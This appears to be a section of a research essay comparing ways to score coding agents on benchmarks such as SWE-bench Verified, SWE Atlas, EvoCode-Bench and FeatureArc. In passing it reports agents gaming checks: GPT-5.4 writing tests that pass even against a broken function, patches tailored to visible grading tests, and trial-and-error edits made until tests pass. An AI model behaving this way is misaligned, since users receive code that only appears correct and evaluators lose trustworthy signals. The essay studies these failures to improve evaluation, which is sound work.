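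The International Olympiad in Informatics (IOI) does not penalize failed submissions. Its 2026 rules divide each task into subtasks and count the contestant's best score on each subtask across all submissions. Contestants may submit up to 50 times per task, usually at most once a minute. An agent could try many variants and would lose no points if a later one broke something that had worked. It would also get points for partial solutions, which earn none in the ICPC.

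When a program fails a test, the submission system reports the test's number and a brief reason, such as a wrong answer or a timeout, but not the test data. Under IOI rules, using repeated submissions to extract that data and tailor a program to it is cheating. A benchmark that gave agents 50 graded attempts would need a similar rule.

The IOI's scoring method also suits software poorly. In an example from the rules, a contestant's first program earns 30 and 10 points on two subtasks and the second earns 0 and 40. The contestant receives 70 points, although each program earns only 40 in total. A developer who received two such patches would still have to combine them into one that works.

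## What a passing final result leaves out

The argument for final scores also depends on premise 5, that the final check measures what users want. Most users want a program that works, which hidden tests can largely establish. They may also want code that colleagues can maintain, an agent that reached its answer by a sound method, and an agent that will succeed again. A final resolution rate doesn't measure these last three qualities, but that is a reason to prefer an early-attempt pass rate only if the early score measures them better.

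### Patches that pass the tests but not the review

In March 2026, METR, a research organisation that evaluates AI models, compared the SWE-bench tests with the judgement of people who maintain the projects. Four maintainers of three Python projects reviewed 296 patches that five models had written for tasks from SWE-bench Verified. The tests had passed 265 of them. METR included the 31 that failed to check whether the tests reject good work, and found that they did on only one of 27 tasks. The maintainers decided whether they would merge each patch or ask for changes, without knowing whether a person or a model had written it.

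Such decisions vary between reviewers, so METR also had the maintainers review 47 of the original human patches, which the projects had already merged. The maintainers accepted only 68% of them. METR therefore divided each model's merge rate by 0.68, which turns a rate of 34% into 50%. Even after adjustment, the maintainers would not have merged roughly half of the AI patches that passed the tests. The adjusted merge rate was on average 24 percentage points below the test score, and the unadjusted rate was 35 points below it.

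Some rejections concerned only style or the project's conventions. Others were for patches that broke other code or did not fix the reported problem, which users would notice too. Claude 4 Opus passed the tests on 60 of the 95 tasks, compared with 51 for Claude 3.7 Sonnet, but the maintainers would have merged hardly any more of its patches. Most of the gain came from patches that passed the tests but had poor code quality.

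The models date from mid-2024 to September 2025, and newer ones may do better. They also had one attempt each, whereas human developers usually revise a patch after review. METR expects that better prompting could solve many of the quality problems and does not present the result as a limit on what agents can do. The maintainers ignored missing tests, which made their reviews more lenient.

All of these patches were first submissions, so the result counts against early-attempt scores as much as final ones. An early score would be a better guide to quality only if patches that pass after a retry tend to be worse than patches that pass on the first attempt. This is plausible when the agent sees the output of the grading tests and fits its patch to them, but an experiment without retries cannot test whether it happens.

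A stricter grader would make both scores better measures. *SWE Atlas* (Raghavendra, Dan and colleagues, 2026) uses one for 70 refactoring tasks, in which an agent reorganises code without changing what it does. A solution must pass the tests and also meet a list of yes-or-no requirements, such as removing the code it replaces. Engineers wrote the lists, and a language model judges each item. Every model would have scored 60% to 80% on the tests alone, but the models met the required items 15 to 40 percentage points less often than they passed the tests.

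The benchmark also has 90 tasks in which the agent writes tests for existing code. The researchers run these tests on both the working program and a deliberately broken version. In one task, the broken version of a function that processes email just returned zero. GPT-5.4 chose a case in which all the messages had already been processed, so the right answer was also zero and its tests passed on both versions. A grader that used only the working program would have accepted them.

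### Lucky passes

Two agents can also reach equally good patches in very different ways. *AGENTLENS* (Sahoo, Mittal and colleagues, 2026) examined 1,136 successful runs by eight models on 47 tasks from SWE-bench Verified. It classified 20.2% of them as "ideal", 69.1% as "solid" and 10.7% as "lucky".

The system labels each action as exploring, implementing, verifying or organising. It merges at least five other successful runs on the same task into a branching map of known solutions and compares the run with that map. A run scores higher if it overlaps more with the map and moves from exploring to implementing to verifying. It loses points for going back to an earlier phase and for repeating a failed action without a relevant change. Runs that score below 47 out of 100 count as lucky.

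The label therefore describes how a run unfolded, not how likely the agent is to succeed again. The map can also contain lucky runs, since it may include any successful run. Sahoo and colleagues sorted the 122 lucky runs into five categories.

| Category | Runs | What happened |
|---|---|---|
| Brute-force convergence | 42 | The agent made repeated, poorly organised attempts until one worked. |
| Incomplete implementation | 41 | The fix was partial, but the tests did not cover the missing part. |
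| Minimal and unverified | 19 | The agent made a quick fix and did not check it. |
| Divergent but valid | 15 | The agent took an unusual but legitimate approach. |
| Excessive exploration | 5 | The run was very long and unfocused. |

Only the brute-force runs, 3.7% of all successful runs, clearly fit the worry that agents stumble on answers by trial and error. The incomplete fixes are a patch quality problem that better tests would catch, and the divergent runs may not have a fault at all.

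The models rank in a different order by the average quality of their successful runs than by pass rate. The pass rates without lucky passes in the table are calculated from the published figures.

| Model | Pass rate | Lucky share of passes | Pass rate without lucky passes | Rank by pass rate | Rank by quality |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 87.9% | 0.5% | 87.5% | 1 | 2 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 86.8% | 1.0% | 85.9% | 2 | 1 |
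| Claude Opus 4.6 | 77.3% | 18.7% | 62.8% | 3 | 6 |
| GPT-5.2-Codex | 64.6% | 19.4% | 52.1% | 4 | 7 |
| GPT-4.1 | 59.9% | 23.2% | 46.0% | 5 | 8 |
| GPT-5.3-Codex | 45.9% | 15.3% | 38.9% | 6 | 5 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 42.9% | 7.6% | 39.6% | 7 | 4 |
| GPT-4o | 34.9% | 4.1% | 33.5% | 8 | 3 |

GPT-4o rises from last place to third, but few users would prefer a model that solves a third of the tasks neatly to one that solves three quarters of them less neatly. If a lucky pass counted as a failure, the order would barely change. Gemini 2.5 Pro and GPT-5.3-Codex would swap places, with less than a point between them. Claude Opus 4.6 would keep third place but lose more than 14 points.

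### Whether trial and error should count against an agent

Sahoo and colleagues argue that agents that succeed by repeated trial and error may behave unpredictably when projects are large, tests are expensive or actions are irreversible. They also found that blind retries wasted 11.4 steps per instance in lucky runs, compared with 2.7 in ideal runs. In a project with few tests, an agent that makes random changes until the tests pass would have no reliable signal to stop.

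Defenders of final scores can reply that an agent is often right to go back after a failure. The agent in the bill-splitting example did so when its edit broke the invoice page, and most successful runs in the command-line study by Zhao and colleagues included a similar recovery. A score that rewards steady progress could penalize an agent for learning that its first idea was wrong.

The two sides disagree more about how to recognise blind retries than about the retries themselves. Two edits in a row may look like guesswork even when an error message led to the second. Running the same task again would provide better evidence. If agents with "lucky" passes usually fail the second time, the trial and error was a sign of weak understanding, but if they usually succeed, it was probably just an inefficient habit.

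*What Resolve Rate Hides* shows that coding agents often work untidily even when they succeed. It covers 2,500 runs on SWE-bench Verified by five combinations of model and harness. In 41% of successful runs and 56% of failed ones, the agent at some point made ten or more searches or file reads in a row without editing or testing anything. These streaks were also about twice as common on hard tasks as on easy ones, so part of the gap between successful and failed runs probably reflects task difficulty.

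Requiring agents to test their work at the end of a run would not have identified the failures. In 63% of successful runs and 58% of failed ones, the agent ran no recognised check among its last five actions after its final edit. Many of these agents may have tested earlier, but this rule would have penalised more than half of the successes.

Records of the steps agents take are more useful than final results for comparing how much work they do. The OpenCode harness resolved 71.4% of tasks with Claude Opus 4.6 and 71.6% with GLM-5, but a typical task took 17 steps with Opus and 33 with GLM-5. The typical share of actions that failed was 4.4% with Opus and 8.3% with GLM-5. In the pair of runs described earlier, Claude Code needed 10 steps and OpenCode needed 49.

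An early-attempt score would not settle the dispute. The agent submitted only once in all of these runs, so neat and untidy routes would get the same score for the first submission. Scoring the first edit would penalise brute force, but it would also penalise agents that learn from a failed test. It would also give full credit to the "minimal and unverified" runs, in which a quick fix happened to be right.

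### One success and the next run

An agent that solves a task once may fail it on the next run, because language models choose their words partly at random and a small early difference can change the rest of the run. *On Randomness in Agentic Evals* (Bjarnason, Silva and Monperrus, 2026) describes two runs of Qwen3-32B on the same task. The runs were identical for 93 tokens, until the model wrote "Let me search" in one and "Let me check" in the other. In the first run, it then searched a single file and put its patch in the wrong place, which broke the program. In the second, it searched the whole directory and solved the task.

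The researchers had turned off deliberate randomness for this test, but technical details such as rounding still caused variation. They collected 60,000 runs on SWE-bench Verified, with three models, two harnesses and two randomness settings. Each of the twelve combinations ran ten times on all 500 tasks. For each combination, the best of the ten scores was 2.2 to 6.0 percentage points higher than the worst. A new agent that scores three points higher than an old one in a single run may therefore be no better.

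The variation is greater for individual tasks. With five runs per task, DeepSWE-preview in the R2E-Gym harness solved 52.9% of tasks at least once (pass@5) but only 15.5% every time (pass^5), a gap of 37.4 points. The study's introduction gives 24.9 points as the largest gap between best-case and worst-case performance, but its results section gives that figure as the largest gain from pass@1 to pass@5.

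Dividing pass^k by the average success rate gives the chance that, after one success, the other k − 1 runs also succeed. The last column of the table shows this for published results, including those from *ROBO-SWE* (Haratian, Ansari and colleagues, 2026), a benchmark of 236 bugs and feature requests from robotics projects.

| Agent | Benchmark | Runs (k) | Average success | Solved every time | Chance that the other runs succeed after one success |
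|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSWE-preview in R2E-Gym | SWE-bench Verified | 5 | 34.4% | 15.5% | 45% |
| Devstral-2 in nano-agent | SWE-bench Verified | 5 | 63.5% | 49.1% | 77% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 in Claude Code | SWE Atlas | 3 | 31.6% | 14.4% | 46% |
| GPT-5.4 in Codex | SWE Atlas | 3 | 43.5% | 29.2% | 67% |
| Claude Opus 5.5 in Claude Code | Robo-SWE | 3 | 56.5% | 51.7% | 92% |

One success therefore predicts the next few runs poorly for some agents and very well for others. Claude Opus 5.5 solved 60.2% of the robotics tasks at least once. Its figures imply that it solved 122 tasks three times, 14 twice and 6 once, so after one success on a task, another run would succeed about 95% of the time.

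The figures on SWE Atlas may be low partly because a language model judges whether a solution meets each required item, and missing one item fails the solution. Hidden tests can also give inconsistent results. When Haratian and colleagues graded 14 tasks at a time on one computer, the developers' own fixes failed on 15 of the robotics tasks, but 11 of those fixes passed when the computer was less busy.

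Measuring consistency can also change a ranking. On SWE Atlas, using the mini-SWE-agent harness, Claude Opus 4.7 averaged 38.9% and GPT-5.4 averaged 38.0%. But GPT-5.4 solved 28.9% of tasks in all three runs, compared with 27.1% for Opus 4.7. Both gaps are small enough to be due to chance.

Bjarnason and colleagues calculate how many runs of the whole benchmark each agent needs before a real difference between two agents is likely to show:

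n = 2 × ((1.96 + 0.84) × σ / Δ)²

σ is the standard deviation of the score across runs, and Δ is the true difference. The two constants give the usual 5% significance level and an 80% chance of detecting the difference. With the median σ of 1.5 points, detecting a two-point difference takes nine runs per agent, and detecting a one-point difference takes 36.

An early-attempt score from a single run is not inherently more stable than a final score. Retries can make the result more or less predictable, depending on the task. Suppose every attempt at a task has the same independent chance of success. If that chance is 50%, the result of one attempt is as unpredictable as possible, while an episode of three attempts succeeds 87.5% of the time. If the chance is only 10%, three attempts raise it to about 27%, which makes the result harder to predict. Repeating whole episodes makes both scores more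 stable.

### Tasks that build on earlier work

In real projects, each change builds on the code the agent left behind, and in BOBA even rare mistakes added up over 20 requests. Two other benchmarks test whether agents can keep building on their own code.

*EvoCode-Bench* (Shen, Chen and colleagues, 2026) contains 26 tasks with 5 to 15 rounds each. In every round, a simulated user makes a new request, and hidden tests then check all requirements that still apply. Some requests correct or contradict earlier ones, so the agent has to keep some earlier requirements and replace others. If any test fails, the task ends and the remaining rounds count as failures.

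The benchmark reports two main scores. For the chain score, each agent attempts every task four times and gets credit for a round if at least one of those runs reaches and passes it. For the single-round score, the agent starts each round from a correct reference solution to the earlier rounds.

| Agent | Single-round score | Chain score | Tasks completed to the last round |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 76.7% | 54.0% | 42.3% |
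| GPT-5.5 | 74.4% | 52.4% | 38.5% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 78.9% | 44.0% | 34.6% |

Claude Opus 4.6 scores highest on single rounds but ranks third on chains. For most of the 13 agents, the chain score is 22 to 40 points lower than the single-round score. Shen and colleagues attribute much of this gap to problems that build up in the agents' own code.

Some of the gap follows from the scoring alone. If an agent had a 77% chance of passing each round of a nine-round task, and its earlier work never caused a later failure, it would get credit for an average of only 34% of the rounds in a single run, because one failure ends the chain. Counting the best of four independent runs would raise this to about 70%. Real runs tend to fail in the same places, so the expected score is between these two figures, as is Claude Opus 4.7's 54.0%.

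The runs also became less consistent as the chains went on. In the first round, all four runs succeeded in 67% of the cases where at least one did. By the fifth round, that share had fallen to 20%.

*FEATUREARC* (Wang, Wu and colleagues, 2026) lets the agent continue after a failure. It takes 73 features from the histories of real projects and divides each into 2 to 10 stages, in the order developers built it. The agent receives one stage at a time and never learns whether it passed. After the last stage, hidden tests check the whole feature.

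Across ten agents, 62.7% of runs passed the first stage and 28.5% ended with a working feature. Claude Opus 5.5 did best on both measures, with 83.6% and 49.3%. A benchmark that tested only the first stage would greatly overstate how often agents finish a feature, though it would rank them in much the same order.

Features that worked usually kept working after later changes. Among runs that passed the tests for new behaviour at every stage, only 7.3% failed the final tests of the complete feature's new behaviour. Final failures more often occurred because the feature had been wrong since an earlier stage and the agent kept building on it. Agents passed a stage's tests for new behaviour in 70.2% of cases when they had succeeded at the previous stage, and in 22.6% when they had failed. Harder features probably explain part of this difference, but it was almost as large when Wang and colleagues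 compared agents on the same stage of the same feature (72.6% and 29.0%).

In 95% of the stages that followed a failure, the agent never noticed the earlier error. It noticed the error in 50 stages and repaired it in 34 of them. Agents could often fix the mistakes they noticed, but they rarely looked for mistakes without a report of failure.

### Stopping at the first failure or grading the final state

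The two benchmarks treat a broken stage differently. Shen and colleagues stop the chain because an agent that continues would need to be able both to repair a broken project and to keep a working one intact. If it failed a later round, nobody could tell which ability it lacked. They acknowledge that their score "deliberately does not measure recovery" and recommend a separate test for it.

Grading only the final state has the opposite effect. The example below uses three invented runs through a four-stage task, in which the tests at each stage cover everything requested so far.

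| Run | Stage 1 | Stage 2 | Stage 3 | Stage 4 | Stop at first failure | Final state | Share of stages passed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| P | Pass | Pass | Pass | Fail | 75% | Fail | 75% |
| Q | Pass | Fail | Pass | Pass | 25% | Pass | 75% |
| R | Fail | Fail | Fail | Pass | 0% | Pass | 25% |

If scoring stops at the first failure, P scores well ahead of Q, because Q can't repair its mistake. Grading only the final state puts Q ahead of P and treats Q the same as R, whose project was broken until the last stage. If the team releases the software after every stage, Q's users get one faulty version and R's users get three. If the team releases only at the end, users of both get a working product.

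The difference depends on how often agents recover from failed stages. Of the 730 runs in FeatureArc, 525 had at least one failed stage, and only 14 of those ended with a working feature. Also requiring every stage to pass would therefore lower the overall success rate from 28.5% to 26.6%. In BOBA, the same kind of requirement lowered the best model's score by about 11 points. Agents would probably recover more often if they learned of their failures, and the choice of score would then matter more.

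Grading the final state also works only if the tests cover the whole feature. In FeatureArc, 273 runs passed the tests for the last stage's request, but 69 of them, about a quarter, failed the tests for the complete feature.

Stopping at the first failure resembles an early-attempt score, since the agent has to get every round right on its first submission. It counts breakage that a final score leaves out, but it doesn't show whether the agent would have fixed the problem in the next round or never noticed it. Benchmark designers can avoid choosing between these scores by letting every chain run to the end and publishing the result of each stage. Researchers could then calculate all three scores in the table from the same runs, and repeat the chains with failure reports to measure how much the reports help.
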